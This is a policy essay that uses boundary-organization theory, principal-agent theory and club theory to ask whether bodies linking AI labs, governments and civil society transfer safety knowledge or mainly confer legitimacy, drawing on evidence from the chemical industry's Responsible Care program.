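# Boundary organizations between AI labs, governments and civil society, and whether they work

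## What a boundary organization is and which AI bodies fit the description

A boundary organization operates between two groups with different work and standards, most often scientists and policymakers. It includes people from both groups, answers to both, and produces things both can use. David Guston, a political scientist, developed the idea in the late 1990s to explain how some institutions kept scientific advice usable when each side of a dispute distrusted the other's experts.

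Many AI bodies roughly resemble boundary organizations. Since 2016, companies that build AI models, governments that might regulate them, and outside groups such as universities, charities and trade unions have set up partnerships, consortia and standards committees. These bodies write guidance, build tests and sometimes pass on information about dangers. It is unclear whether they get safety knowledge to people who lack it and can act on it, or mainly make companies and governments look responsible. Guston's concept of a boundary organization is a useful place to start because it sets conditions that a body can fail to meet.

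### Boundary work and boundary objects

The concept of a boundary organization grew out of an argument about what science is. Philosophers had long looked for the feature that separates science from everything else, while the sociologist Thomas Gieryn studied how and why scientists draw that line in public. In *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science* (1983), Gieryn gave the name "boundary work" to picking out certain characteristics of science to set it apart from a rival activity and win authority, money or independence. One of his examples is John Tyndall, a physicist who lectured at the Royal Institution in Victorian London and wanted more public funding and more science teaching. The clergy were one obstacle, and to counter them Tyndall described science as empirical, since it checks its claims against observed facts. Engineers and mechanics were another, because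 many Britons credited them rather than scientists with the steam engine and the telegraph. Tyndall responded by describing science as theoretical, a search for the hidden causes behind the facts. Gieryn did not think Tyndall was dishonest, since science is both empirical and theoretical and Tyndall stressed whichever suited the opponent. The line between science and politics is therefore not fixed, and the people who draw it usually have something at stake.

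If the line keeps moving, cooperation across it needs some other support. Susan Leigh Star and James Griesemer (1989), in *Institutional Ecology, 'Translations' and Boundary Objects*, found one in the early records of a natural history museum at Berkeley. They called it a boundary object, which is something that several groups can each adapt to their own needs while it stays recognizably the same thing for all of them. The museum's animal specimens are an example. A trapper wanted a skin to sell, an amateur collector wanted to preserve a piece of California's wildlife, and Joseph Grinnell, the museum's first director, wanted data for theories about how climate and habitat limit where a species lives. They could disagree on why the animal mattered as long as they followed Grinnell's rules for labels and field notes, since a specimen was useless to him without a record of where and when it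 was caught. Star and Griesemer concluded that people can work together without consensus.

A technical standard can do the same job in AI. According to *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024), standards for the most capable models can turn regulation into working requirements, give companies clear guidelines, and supply a common baseline for testing. A regulator, an engineer and an outside evaluator could each use the same document for one of these purposes.

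### Guston's three criteria

Boundary objects last only as long as both sides accept them. A researcher may use a patent to establish priority while a politician counts patents to measure research output, but either can stop at any time. People can also move the line between science and politics too far. Guston (2001), in *Boundary Organizations in Environmental Policy and Science*, accepted that flexible boundary work could threaten important values and interests, and proposed the boundary organization as one way to stabilize it.

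The fullest statement of the criteria comes from a workshop held at Rutgers University in December 1999. According to Guston, Clark and colleagues (2000), in *Report of the Workshop on Boundary Organizations in Environmental Policy and Science*, a boundary organization meets three conditions:

1. It gives people the opportunity, and sometimes the incentive, to create and use boundary objects or "standardized packages".
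2. It involves people from both sides of the boundary, and also professionals who often mediate between them.
3. It exists at the frontier of the two social worlds and has a distinct line of accountability to each.

A standardized package is similar to a boundary object but more robust, and it changes how people on both sides of the boundary work. The workshop's example was a model agreement for joint research between government scientists and private firms.

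The accountability condition is the most important one, and Guston took it from principal-agent theory, the study of delegation. A principal delegates work to an agent, supplies its resources and can withdraw them. Delegation can go wrong when the agent knows things the principal does not or does things the principal cannot see, so principals use incentives and monitoring. A boundary organization is an agent with principals on both sides of the boundary, and Guston expected this to keep it stable because it has to satisfy both. The idea that such organizations also help usable knowledge cross the boundary was a hypothesis, which the workshop was meant to check for plausibility. Its participants did not claim to have tested it.

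David Cash's case study for the workshop illustrates the conditions with irrigation on the High Plains of the central United States, where farmers were drawing down an aquifer beneath parts of eight states. County extension educators took research from the state agricultural colleges to farmers, and took farmers' questions back to the researchers. They also helped the two groups build models of crops, groundwater and farm economics. These models were boundary objects because they needed realistic inputs from the farmers and a technical basis from the scientists, and neither group could have made them both relevant and scientifically sound alone. The college employed each educator, but an elected county committee helped set the educator's priorities and could recommend hiring or firing. An educator who neglected either side could therefore lose the job.

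Organization theorists use a similar term, "boundary-spanning", for nearly the reverse arrangement. A boundary-spanning unit deals with the outside world on behalf of its own organization. It brings in resources, looks for opportunities and responds to threats, which helps insulate the organization from outside political authority. A company's government-relations office is an example. An advisory council that a company appoints and can dissolve may work the same way, by giving critics a seat but no control. Guston and colleagues allowed that a boundary organization may also bring outsiders into its decision-making, but it tries to keep the balance between its principals, and it gets its stability from answering to outside authorities. As a rough test, a body answers to an outsider who can cut its budget, vote on its board or remove its staff, but probably not to one who can only complain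 or leave.

### Why AI has at least three sides

In the High Plains case, college researchers held the knowledge, and restrictions on pumping would have fallen on somebody else. AI lacks that separation. The frontier labs, meaning the companies that develop the most capable general-purpose models, know more than anyone about how those models behave, and they would also have to follow any safety rule.

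The Health Effects Institute, another of the workshop's cases, comes closer. The US Environmental Protection Agency and the car industry jointly funded it to study the health effects of air pollution, so a regulated industry was one of its two principals too. But the institute could hire independent scientists to study exhaust fumes, whereas outsiders can study an unreleased AI model or a lab's internal incident reports only if the lab gives them access or a law requires it to. A body between labs and governments therefore needs the labs' cooperation to get information and some independence from them to be believed.

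Civil society is a third side, alongside labs and governments. It includes academics, charities, unions, consumer groups and others who speak for people affected by AI, and who often have evidence of harm that neither labs nor governments have collected. A body can be accountable to labs and governments but leave these groups out, or be accountable to labs and charities but have no tie to any government. Labs compete with each other, so a warning passed from one to another also crosses a boundary. Any claim that an AI body is accountable to "both sides" therefore needs to specify which sides.

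### The AI bodies

The main bodies fall into four kinds. An industry consortium has companies as members. A multistakeholder partnership also admits civil society groups and universities. A standards body drafts technical or management standards through a formal procedure. A government AI institute is a technical unit that tests models and works with labs. The table includes the British and American institutes for comparison.

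| Body | Founded | Members | Main output | Boundary objects? | Both sides and mediators? | Accountable to each side? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partnership on AI | 2016 | Companies, civil society groups, universities | Guidance on responsible AI practice | Yes | Companies and civil society, with its own staff between them | Partly: companies and non-profits have equal board seats; no such line to governments |
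| Frontier Model Forum | 2023 | Frontier labs and other large AI developers | Safety practices, technical reports, information sharing | Yes | No: companies only, with professional staff | No: member companies fund and oversee it |
| MLCommons | 2020 | Chip, cloud and AI companies, with academics | Benchmarks for computing speed and for model safety | Yes | Partly: companies and researchers | Weakly: to its members, mostly companies |
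| C2PA (Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity) | 2021 | Technology and media organizations | Specification for recording where an image, video or sound file came from | Yes | Partly: technology firms and publishers | No: leading members, nearly all companies, steer it |
| ISO/IEC SC 42 | 2017 | National standards bodies | International AI standards | Yes | Largely: national delegations mix company, government and academic experts | Indirectly, through the national bodies |
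| CEN-CENELEC JTC 21 | 2021 | European national standards bodies | Standards to support the EU's AI Act | Yes | Largely, as for SC 42 | Partly: to the national bodies and to the European Commission, which requests the standards |
| NIST AI Consortium | 2023 | Companies, universities, non-profits, state and local governments | Methods for measuring and evaluating AI | Yes | Yes, with government staff as conveners | Mostly to one side, the US government |
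| UK AI Security Institute (AISI) | 2023 | None: a government unit | Model tests and safety research | Yes | Works with labs, as part of government | No: to the UK government |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | 2023 | None: a government unit | Model tests and guidelines | Yes | Works with labs, as part of government | No: to the US government |

All of these bodies make something that different groups can use for their own ends, so that condition rules out almost nothing. The accountability condition does separate them, and some bodies that people call boundary organizations clearly fail it.

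The Frontier Model Forum most clearly fails to fit the description. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced it in a joint statement, reproduced in Google's *Frontier Model Forum*, and the Forum's *Membership* page in June 2025 also listed Amazon and Meta. Members must show that they can develop frontier models or deploy them at scale, and must commit to funding the Forum for at least three years, so no charity or ministry could qualify. On its *Our mission* page, the Forum names government, academia and civil society among the groups with which it wants to share information, but it also describes a board drawn from the member firms and a budget that comes from their fees. Outsiders are an audience for the Forum's work and have no control over it. The Forum also states there that it does not lobby. This is boundary work much like Tyndall's, because it puts the Forum on the technical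 side of a line between safety expertise and politics. The same problem would apply to a Standards Authority for Frontier AI, which Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*.

The Forum could still be useful even though it doesn't meet the definition, because companies may well tell each other things in a closed group that they would not say in front of a regulator. But Guston expects boundary organizations to be stable and balanced because two principals pull them in different directions, and that reasoning does not apply to the Forum.

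The Partnership on AI comes closer to fitting the description. According to its *Transparency and Governance* page, its bylaws require equal numbers of directors from for-profit companies and non-profit organizations. The directors approve the overall research strategy but do not decide what individual projects conclude, a rule that the Partnership presents as protection against companies dictating the results. Companies and philanthropic foundations supply the money, so a civil society group can have a vote on the board and still lack a principal's strongest power, which is to withdraw funding. Governments have no guaranteed place in this arrangement, so the Partnership is at best a boundary organization between companies and civil society.

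The standards bodies answer to their principals indirectly. SC 42 is a joint committee of the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission, in which national standards bodies such as Britain's BSI vote. A lab employee or civil servant who wants to influence a draft usually goes through a national delegation. JTC 21 works similarly for the European standards organizations CEN and CENELEC, but the European Commission requested its AI Act standards. Following one of these standards gives companies a presumption of compliance with the law only after the Commission has published a reference to that standard. The Commission can therefore withhold a presumption that the committee and the companies both want. Of all the AI bodies, JTC 21 is the most firmly accountable to a public authority that does not also run it.

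The AI Consortium convened by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the US Department of Commerce, has the widest participation. The first members that NIST (2024) listed included Anthropic, Apple, the safety research group Apollo Research, Bank of America and a technology institute of the AFL-CIO, the American trade union federation. The Frontier Model Forum also joined (Frontier Model Forum, *FMF Joins USAISI Consortium as a Founding Member*), so a body sometimes treated as an intermediary represents industry here. Organizations take part by signing a cooperative research and development agreement with NIST, which closely resembles the standardized package that the Rutgers workshop had in mind. NIST requires each agreement to name every individual who contributes, even informally or for a short time.

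Those agreements also show that NIST decides what the consortium is for. In May 2026 NIST dropped "Safety Institute" from the consortium's name and redirected its work toward measurement, innovation and adoption, as ANSI's *NIST Expands and Renames Its AI Consortium, Invites New Members* (2026) describes. The trade outlet MeriTalk reported that existing members did not have to reapply but did have to sign an amendment accepting the new scope. Members can leave or decline to contribute, which gives the large labs some bargaining power.

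The UK AISI and CAISI each clearly belong to one principal, their national government. The two governments announced them in November 2023, CAISI under the name US AI Safety Institute. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) describes them as technical government bodies without regulatory powers, and lists acting as a bridge between governments, industry and society among their functions. That is a boundary organization's job, but a body that belongs to one side can also do it. By March 2026, NIST (2026) listed spreading AI through the US economy and tracking competition with China among CAISI's focus areas. Labs can influence such institutes by granting or refusing access to their models, and the 2024 paper notes critics' worry that closeness to industry might affect the institutes' impartiality. However, neither labs nor civil society appoint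 their leaders or set their budgets.

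## What theory predicts and how to tell knowledge transfer from legitimacy

Most AI bodies answer mainly to one side. How much that matters depends on why Guston thought answering to a second side would help, and his reason concerns what an agent can hide from a principal.

### Delegation and the second principal

Before delegating a job, the principal can't tell which agent would do it well, which economists call adverse selection or hidden information. Afterward, the principal can't see whether the agent is doing the job, which is called moral hazard or hidden behavior. *Retiring the Social Contract for Science* (Guston, 2000, Issues in Science and Technology) explains both through insurance. The people most interested in buying health insurance are those most likely to need it, and they know more about their health than the insurer does. Fire insurance gives the owner of a building a reason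 to burn it down. Insurers respond with monitoring, such as medical examinations, and with incentives, such as credits for installing sprinklers. A government that relies on frontier labs to test their own models has the same two problems. It cannot easily tell which labs are careful or how hard a lab looked for dangers before declaring a model safe.

Monitoring does not reliably prevent shirking, because it costs money. *Principal–agent theory and research policy* (Braun and Guston, 2003) describes a game devised by Barend van der Meulen in which the principal either trusts or monitors and the agent either complies or shirks. If the principal trusts, the agent can save effort by shirking. If the agent shirks, the principal does better to monitor. Under monitoring, the agent does better to comply, but once the agent complies, the principal can save money by trusting again. One of them therefore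 always has a reason to switch. Cooperation becomes possible if they expect to deal with each other for a long time, and van der Meulen thought an intermediary could help sustain it.

Guston's boundary organization is an intermediary of this kind whose two principals want different things. If it leans too far toward one, the other can withdraw its support, so the safest course is to produce work that both can use. Guston and colleagues give the example of the Office of Technology Assessment, which analyzed technical questions for the US Congress. Democrats and Republicans both sat on its governing board and used its reports, and Guston credits this for the office's neutrality at a time when other policy analysis organizations were becoming politicized. The office negotiated partisan differences within each study, then issued a report that either party could cite.

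A new Republican Congress abolished the Office of Technology Assessment in 1995, mainly to show it was serious about cutting spending. This is awkward for the theory because answering to two parties, though it may have kept the office neutral, did not save it once one party could cut off its funding alone. A boundary organization's security therefore depends on how much power its weaker principal has to protect it.

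A second principal may not make an agent behave better. Braun and Guston note that principals can limit shirking by using several agents, which creates something like a market, whereas having several principals tends to favor the agent. An agent with two principals can blame each for its failure to satisfy the other. Guston's argument works best when the principals want opposed things and can both see what the agent does. Neither condition is guaranteed in AI. A government that wants its domestic industry to grow and a lab that wants to release a model quickly may agree on most of what matters, and then the second principal does little to discipline the agent.

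### Credibility, salience and a fair process

A stable body can still produce reports that nobody uses. In *Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries*, Cash, Clark and colleagues (2002) asked what makes people use scientific information. They started with the simple case of one scientist advising one official. The official will use the advice only if it is salient, meaning that it bears on a choice the official faces. If a second scientist disagrees, the official has to decide whom to believe, so credibility matters too. If there is a second official with different interests, legitimacy also matters, because each official will want to know whether the process took their concerns seriously.

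Cash and colleagues call this last quality legitimacy. They consider information legitimate if the people concerned think the process that produced it was unbiased and respected their interests. Most people use the word more broadly, to mean that an institution is accepted as acting rightfully.

One theory holds that information must meet a minimum standard of credibility, salience and legitimacy for every audience that matters, and that extra credibility cannot make up for missing salience or an unfair process. The Global Biodiversity Assessment involved plenty of expertise, but the governments it was meant for had little interest in the questions it covered and largely ignored it. In the early years of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, participants from developing countries objected that it had too few scientists and perspectives from their part of the world, which more peer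 review would not have fixed.

Improving one quality can damage another. When officials help choose the research questions, the answers become more relevant, but the science looks political. Excluding officials protects its credibility at the expense of relevance. Plant breeders at CIMMYT, an international research center for maize and wheat, were once wary of involving farmers because they wanted standardized trials. Such breeding programs produced crops that didn't suit local conditions and lacked qualities farmers wanted, such as good taste or the ability to store well. The center then began experimenting with ways for farmers and breeders to work together, but Cash and colleagues left the effects to future research.

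Sometimes the qualities rise or fall together. Before the cod stocks off Newfoundland and Labrador collapsed, government scientists estimated their size partly from the offshore fleet's catches. They had no similar way to include the inshore fishermen, whose catches were falling. These fishermen complained that the process was unfair, and it also missed evidence that the stock was in trouble. Leaving civil society groups out of an AI body may likewise make its process less fair and its information worse, since it could miss their evidence of harm.

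According to *Knowledge systems for sustainable development* (2003), effective systems provide communication, translation and mediation across boundaries. Communication means regular two-way exchange. Translation deals with jargon and different ideas of what counts as a clear answer. Mediation deals with conflicts of interest. Cash and colleagues describe it as making the boundary selectively porous, so that users' questions reach the researchers but political pressure on the analysis does not.

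The Pacific ENSO Applications Center, which has forecast the local effects of El Niño on US-affiliated Pacific islands since 1994, did all of this. It met regularly with water managers, farmers and emergency officials, learned what they needed to know, taught them how to read a forecast and fed their local data into the climate models. A US government agency funded it by contract, and local agencies could stop working with it if the forecasts weren't useful. Southern Africa had no equivalent organization. Farmers there often did not get forecasts in time or did not know how to interpret them, and some may have lacked the means to act on them.

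These comparisons are suggestive but few, and the places compared also differ in wealth and in the strength of local government. Cash and colleagues present their organizational lessons as hypotheses. They say that the minimum levels exist but not where they lie, so anyone explaining a failure afterward can always find some quality that fell short. To test the claim properly, a researcher would have to rate the information before finding out whether anybody used it.

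### Bodies with more than two sides

Clark Miller, who contributed a case study to the workshop report by Guston and colleagues, thought Guston's account was too simple in putting science on one side and politics on the other. Miller studied the Subsidiary Body for Scientific and Technological Advice, a committee of government representatives under the UN climate convention. Despite the committee's name, its members behaved more like a legislative subcommittee than a group of expert advisers. They asked others for advice, judged its value and occasionally set up new expert groups.

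Many of the issues the committee handled mixed fact and value, and Miller called these hybrids. A rule for counting greenhouse gas emissions, for example, involves deciding what is worth counting as well as how to measure it. Miller proposed the term "hybrid management" for the work of dealing with such issues. The committee combined technical and political choices into usable standards. It also exposed assumptions buried in expert claims. Deciding by consensus helped with this, because any country could hold up an issue until it got a hearing. The committee also decided which institution should deal with which question, coordinated the institutions' work, and tried to make the results believable to very different audiences.

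A threshold for when an AI model is too dangerous to release is a hybrid in Miller's sense. Tests can measure how much a model helps someone trying to make a weapon, but not how much help is acceptable. Miller also argued that Guston's theory understates the power of these organizations, because a committee that sorts questions into "technical" and "political" can have considerable power. In AI, a standards committee could treat a question about acceptable risk as a question about measurement, and settle it with few of the people who bear the risk taking part.

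This kind of cooperation can work even when the sides share few goals. O'Mahony and Bechky (2008), in *Boundary Organizations*, interviewed and observed people in four open-source software projects whose members challenged the proprietary model of software but collaborated with firms that defended it. The projects created boundary organizations and adapted their arrangements on governance, membership, ownership and control over production, while leaving the larger disagreement alone. But the projects had software that the firms wanted, and a charity that joins an AI partnership may have nothing a lab needs as badly, apart from its good name.

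Rival companies can also benefit from a go-between. *Open data partnerships between firms and universities* (Perkmann and Schildt, 2015) examines the Structural Genomics Consortium, a partnership that makes the structures of medically relevant proteins public. The paper found that firms could disclose their research problems through the consortium with less damage to their competitive position, which it calls "mediated revealing". The consortium also let academic scientists pursue their own goals, which made them more willing to work on an agenda shaped by industry. A lab that discovers a flaw in its safeguards has a similar worry about telling a competitor directly. Mediated revealing is the best theoretical argument for a closed industry consortium, and it doesn't depend on the consortium being accountable to a government.

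In *On Being All Things to All People* (2012), John Parker and Beatrice Crona studied a university-based boundary organization that could not meet all its stakeholders' demands at once. They concluded that such an organization does not settle into the stable middle position that Guston described, and that its managers have to keep negotiating among conflicting demands. It then matters whose demands give way, and stakeholders who can withdraw money or access have an advantage.

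### A simulation of experts who cross the boundary

Most of this evidence comes from case studies. Boissin (2009), in *Boundary Organizations*, observed that nobody had formally proved that these bodies help experts from different fields arrive at dominant opinions. Boissin tested the idea with a multi-agent simulation, a computer model in which many simple agents interact and produce patterns the researcher can observe.

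The model had 200 agents, half representing scientists and half economists. Their opinions could vary along two dimensions, one for each field. Agents met in pairs and could change each other's opinions. An agent's credibility affected how far it influenced others, and its uncertainty set how distant an opinion could be and still have an effect. Uncertainty shrank as an agent had more exchanges, so opinions eventually settled. Ordinary agents could talk only within their own field. Boissin represented a boundary organization by letting some agents talk to agents in both fields, and raised the share of these agents from zero to 50%. The model ran ten times at each setting, for 1,000 time steps per run.

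When boundary-crossers made up 5% of the agents, the number of opinions held by more than 1% of the population fell by 11%. With 30% the fall was 32%, and adding more had no further effect. The number of opinions held by at least a tenth of the agents rose by 19% with 5% crossing. Without any crossers, the seven most popular opinions accounted for half of the agents. With 5% crossing, the top four did, and with 15%, the top three. The time opinions took to settle barely changed.

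Boissin saw this as support for boundary organizations, since a decision-maker would have fewer positions to compare. But the simulation measures agreement and has no correct answer, so the agents could be converging on a mistake. It also has no decision-maker who uses the result, no principals, and no agents with secrets or a reason to mislead. Losing minority opinions could even be harmful. The inshore fishermen of Newfoundland, for example, held a minority view of the cod stock and were right. The result supports the narrower claim that a few go-betweens can noticeably increase consensus among people who are already willing to talk.

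### Symbolic adoption and capture

A different tradition starts from the possibility that organizations join such bodies for appearances. *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977), by the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan, argues that an organization needs outsiders to accept it and can win acceptance by adopting the offices, policies and procedures that people expect a responsible organization to have. If these don't fit how its staff work, the organization keeps both but lets them diverge, which Meyer and Rowan called decoupling. It also avoids close inspection, which would reveal the gap.

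This doesn't require anyone to lie. A lab's policy staff may sincerely believe in the guidance they helped a partnership write, while the engineers who release models have never read it. Many labs have adopted similar safety policies, but that is weak evidence that they have learned anything about safety from one another. The workshop report by Guston and colleagues mentions Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell, who found that organizations in the same field also grow alike through political pressure, imitation when they are uncertain, and shared professional training.

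Governments can use knowledge in this way too. In *The political functions of expert knowledge*, Boswell (2008) distinguished using expertise instrumentally, to make better decisions, from two symbolic uses. The legitimizing use makes an organization more credible, and strengthens its claim to money or jurisdiction, because people see it drawing on experts. The substantiating use lends authority to a position the organization already holds. In a 2014 article for LSE, Boswell judged that policymakers in Britain, Germany and the European Commission valued much of the immigration research they used, and probably most of it, for these symbolic reasons. The proportion could be lower in more technical fields.

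Boswell used how much governments publicized research as one of three indicators of what they used it for. Research needs an audience if it is meant to impress people, but not if it is only meant to improve a decision. By the same reasoning, a government or AI lab that advertises its membership of a safety body but can't name anything it did differently as a result looks more like a symbolic user. Publicity alone proves little, though, because a body that writes public guidance has to publicize it.

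A separate worry is that industry will capture the organization. In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that industries often acquire the regulation that governs them and shape it for their own benefit. Unlike merely symbolic adoption, which changes little, capture does have effects, and they favor whoever captured the body. An AI standards committee might, for example, write requirements that only the largest labs can afford to meet, or define harm so narrowly that the labs' current products pass.

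Capture can happen without bribery or bad faith. Braun and Guston describe research councils, which distribute government money to scientists and have to work closely with them to do it. After the Second World War, scientists' interests came to dominate the councils, and by the early 2000s political interests seemed to be taking over. An AI body that depends on labs for access to models, technical staff and money is vulnerable to the same gradual capture. William Clark, another participant in Guston's workshop, thought boundary organizations needed outside reviewers to check whether one principal had "stolen the agenda".

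### Club theory

In Matthew Potoski and Aseem Prakash's theory, companies join voluntary environmental programs for their own benefit and still behave better. *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance* (2005) and their later work treat these programs as clubs in the economic sense, which provide something that members can share without using it up but can deny to outsiders. Here, the shared good is the reputation that comes with membership. Customers, investors or regulators treat members more favorably, and in return members do more to protect the environment than the law requires.

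The benefit has to be limited to members. If an AI consortium persuades a government to postpone regulation, labs outside the consortium also gain without contributing. A certificate that large customers ask for before buying is a better club good, because a lab that hasn't joined can't show one.

Members also have to keep their promises, and an illustrative calculation shows how much this depends on monitoring. Suppose that membership is worth 5 to a firm and that complying with the club's rules costs 3. If the club detects a cheat, it expels the firm, which then loses the 5. A firm that complies ends up with 5 − 3 = 2. A firm that cheats saves the 3 but keeps the 5 only if it escapes detection. If the probability of detection is *p*, cheating is worth 5 × (1 − *p*) on average. Complying is at least as good when

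2 ≥ 5 × (1 − *p*), which means *p* ≥ 0.6.

So the firm complies only if detection is at least 60% likely. More generally, the required probability is the cost of complying divided by the value of membership. If compliance costs 4, for instance because a safety test delays a product, detection has to be 80% likely. If it costs more than 5, the firm would do better to leave, however closely it is monitored. And if the club never expels anyone, the firm always does better by cheating.

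A legal backstop lowers the chance of detection needed for compliance. Suppose a firm caught cheating also pays a fine of 5. Cheating is then worth 5 × (1 − *p*) − 5 × *p* on average, and the firm complies once the chance of detection, *p*, reaches 30%, half the earlier figure. This matters for AI because a consortium may have little ability to look inside its members' labs.

The calculation treats all firms alike, but firms with poor records usually have the most to gain from joining. Outsiders often know little about a firm except that it belongs to a club, so they give every member the same reputation. Joining therefore improves a distrusted firm's reputation much more than a trusted firm's. Health insurers have the same problem with sick applicants. The figures in this table are again illustrative.

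| | Firm with a good record | Firm with a poor record |
|---|---|---|
| Value of membership | 2 | 8 |
| Cost of complying | 1 | 6 |
| Gain from joining and complying | 1 | 2 |
| Gain from joining and cheating, with no monitoring | 2 | 8 |
| Detection probability needed for compliance | 50% | 75% |

The poor performer gains more from joining whether or not it complies, and the difference is largest if nobody checks. At a detection probability of 60%, the good performer complies and gains 1. The poor performer cheats, because it can expect to gain 3.2 that way and only 2 by complying. If outsiders eventually notice that members are no safer than other firms, membership loses its value and good performers have little reason to stay. The opposite can happen if the club checks carefully and expels cheats, because poor performers then join only if they are prepared to improve. Club theory therefore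 doesn't predict that voluntary bodies fail in general, and researchers have tested it in industries such as chemicals.

### A test with four links

Guston's measure of success can't distinguish knowledge transfer from legitimacy. Guston and colleagues say that a boundary organization succeeds by pleasing the principals on both sides. Suppose a minister wants voters to see that the government is doing something about AI, and a lab wants to avoid binding rules. A body that holds well-attended meetings and publishes general principles would please them both. It would count as a success even if nobody learned anything from it, and it might be more stable than a body that kept bringing them bad news.

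Guston's fellow participants seem to have seen some of the difficulty. Charles Powers, who had helped to found the Health Effects Institute, thought that a boundary organization must care more about competent truth-seeking than about its own survival. Clark said that the bodies that work do change research agendas, but asked whether they change what users decide. If knowledge transfer means that safety-relevant information reaches someone who lacked it and can act on it, and changes what they do, then a claim of transfer has four links that can each be checked:

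1. The information was new to the recipient.
2. It reached someone able to act on it.
3. A decision changed.
4. The decision would not have changed otherwise.

Suppose one lab finds a way around the safeguards that stop its model from helping with biological weapons, and sends a description to a second lab through a consortium. The first link in the chain fails if the second lab's security team already knew of the method. The second fails if the description goes to the policy staff and no further. The third fails if the lab does nothing different, such as adding a filter or delaying a release. Adding a sentence to its published safety policy would not be enough. The fourth fails if an academic paper describing the same method came out that week and would have prompted the same filter.

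Each link requires different evidence. Dated internal documents can show what the recipient knew beforehand, and distribution lists can show who received a warning. Records of tests, code changes and release dates can show whether practice changed. The last link is the hardest to establish, because nobody can observe what would have happened without the body. The best substitutes are close timing, comparison with similar labs that did not get the information, and accounts from people who had no reason to give the body credit.

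Evaluators also have to rule out other channels, because a partnership can easily get credit for knowledge that traveled by another route. *Achieving Conservation Science that Bridges the Knowledge–Action Boundary* lists several arrangements besides boundary organizations that can link research to management, including scientists who work inside government agencies and formal ties between agencies and research institutions. AI has equivalents, such as researchers who take what they know from a lab to a government institute when they change jobs.

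The test is strict and will miss some real influence. A body might gradually change how officials think about a risk without affecting any single decision a researcher could point to. A warning might also help a lab by confirming that its existing plan was right, without changing what the lab does. Someone applying the test should therefore report how far along the chain the evidence goes, and not treat every incomplete chain as proof that the body is a sham.

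Evidence that a body confers legitimacy doesn't count against knowledge transfer, because the same body can do both. A lab may join a consortium mainly to look responsible and then receive a warning there that leads it to fix a serious flaw. Transfer may even require legitimacy. Cash and colleagues found that people disregard information from a process they consider unfair, and companies are unlikely to report embarrassing failures to a body they don't trust. Outsiders can easily see a body's reputation, but they usually can't see the information passing through it. Confidential exchanges leave few public records, so a lack of evidence of transfer should count less against a closed consortium than against a partnership whose main product is public guidance.

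## Evidence from chemicals, nuclear power and air-pollution research

The US chemical industry provides the best available test of whether a voluntary industry body changes what its members do. In 1989 its main trade association started a safety and environmental program called Responsible Care. Federal law required both members and non-members of the association to report their toxic emissions, so researchers could compare the two groups over many years, which nobody can yet do for AI bodies.

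### Responsible Care and pollution

Responsible Care was the chemical industry's response to bad publicity. In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) reports that the share of the public with a favorable opinion of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. Most people did not distinguish one chemical company from another, so a careless firm damaged its competitors' reputations as well as its own. The Chemical Manufacturers Association, now the American Chemistry Council, made the program a condition of membership.

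The program's codes contained more than 100 management practices but set no emission limits. Members had to keep reducing waste, but each decided by how much. King and Lenox point out that a scheme to use less office paper could have satisfied the rule. Each company assessed its own progress every year and sent the association a report signed by its chief executive. One of the association's board members called its approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist." The association's policy was to expel persistent offenders, but it had never expelled anyone.

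King and Lenox studied whether this could work. Many economists expected firms to join for the reputation and then shirk. Other scholars expected members to improve even without penalties, because executives would feel embarrassed in front of their peers, adopt new norms and learn better methods from one another. The association held thousands of meetings a year where members could have influenced one another in these ways.

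King and Lenox used the Toxic Release Inventory, a federal register of plants' emissions, for 1987 to 1996. Their sample had 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 firms. Only 130 of the firms were members in 1990 and 160 in 1996, but they were large and owned about a third of the plants. King and Lenox weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of isopropyl alcohol. They estimated what a plant of a given size and type would normally emit each year, and scored every plant by how far its emissions were above or below that level.

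Large, well-known firms and those that specialized in chemicals were more likely to be members. So were firms that polluted more than similar firms, which is the adverse selection that club theory predicts. These firms did not necessarily join in bad faith, since they also had more to learn. King and Lenox acknowledged that members might have looked dirtier only because they reported their emissions more carefully.

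After joining, members improved their emissions, relative to what was normal for similar plants, more slowly than non-members did, by about 0.045 of a standard deviation a year. When King and Lenox used a fixed-effects model, which removes lasting differences between firms, the gap was no longer statistically significant, but this estimate relied on only the few firms that joined or left during the period. They therefore advised caution about saying that the program did harm, and were more confident that it had not helped its members improve faster than other firms.

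King and Lenox also compared the years before and after the program began. From 1990, the annual rate of decline in emissions increased by about 11 percentage points among non-members but only about 2 points among members. The difference remained significant with fixed effects. They suggested that the program may have drawn critics' attention to the companies outside it, so that non-members benefited more.

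Responsible Care would have looked like a success without the comparison group, because the whole industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the period. The industry still publicizes results of this kind. BIC Magazine's *Responsible Care companies deliver third consecutive year* carries an American Chemistry Council announcement that reports record safety performance among its members and credits the program with making operations safer. A falling injury rate among members is evidence of the program's effect only if non-members did worse.

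King and Lenox's results did not rule out self-selection. The program will look worse than it is if the firms that join are the ones that struggle to cut pollution, and better if they were going to cut it anyway. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) dealt with this problem in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* by using instrumental variables, which are factors that affect whether a firm joins but do not directly affect how much a particular plant pollutes.

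An earlier draft, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, explains the idea with Dow Chemical. If local regulators in New Jersey force Dow to clean up a plant there, meeting the program's standards then costs Dow less, so it is more likely to join. Joining would also make its Louisiana plant part of a member firm, but the pressure in New Jersey gives Dow no direct reason to cut pollution in Louisiana. Any difference in pollution between the Louisiana plant and similar plants outside the program is therefore more likely to be due to membership.

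With this method, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger found that members' plants emitted 15.9% more toxicity-weighted pollution than equivalent plants outside the program. Pollution at the average plant was falling by 4% a year, so the difference amounts to roughly four years of progress. The estimate depends on the assumption that a firm's plants don't learn pollution control from one another. If Dow also installed the New Jersey equipment in Louisiana, the comparison would be biased. The draft describes statistical checks on this assumption, but they can't prove it.

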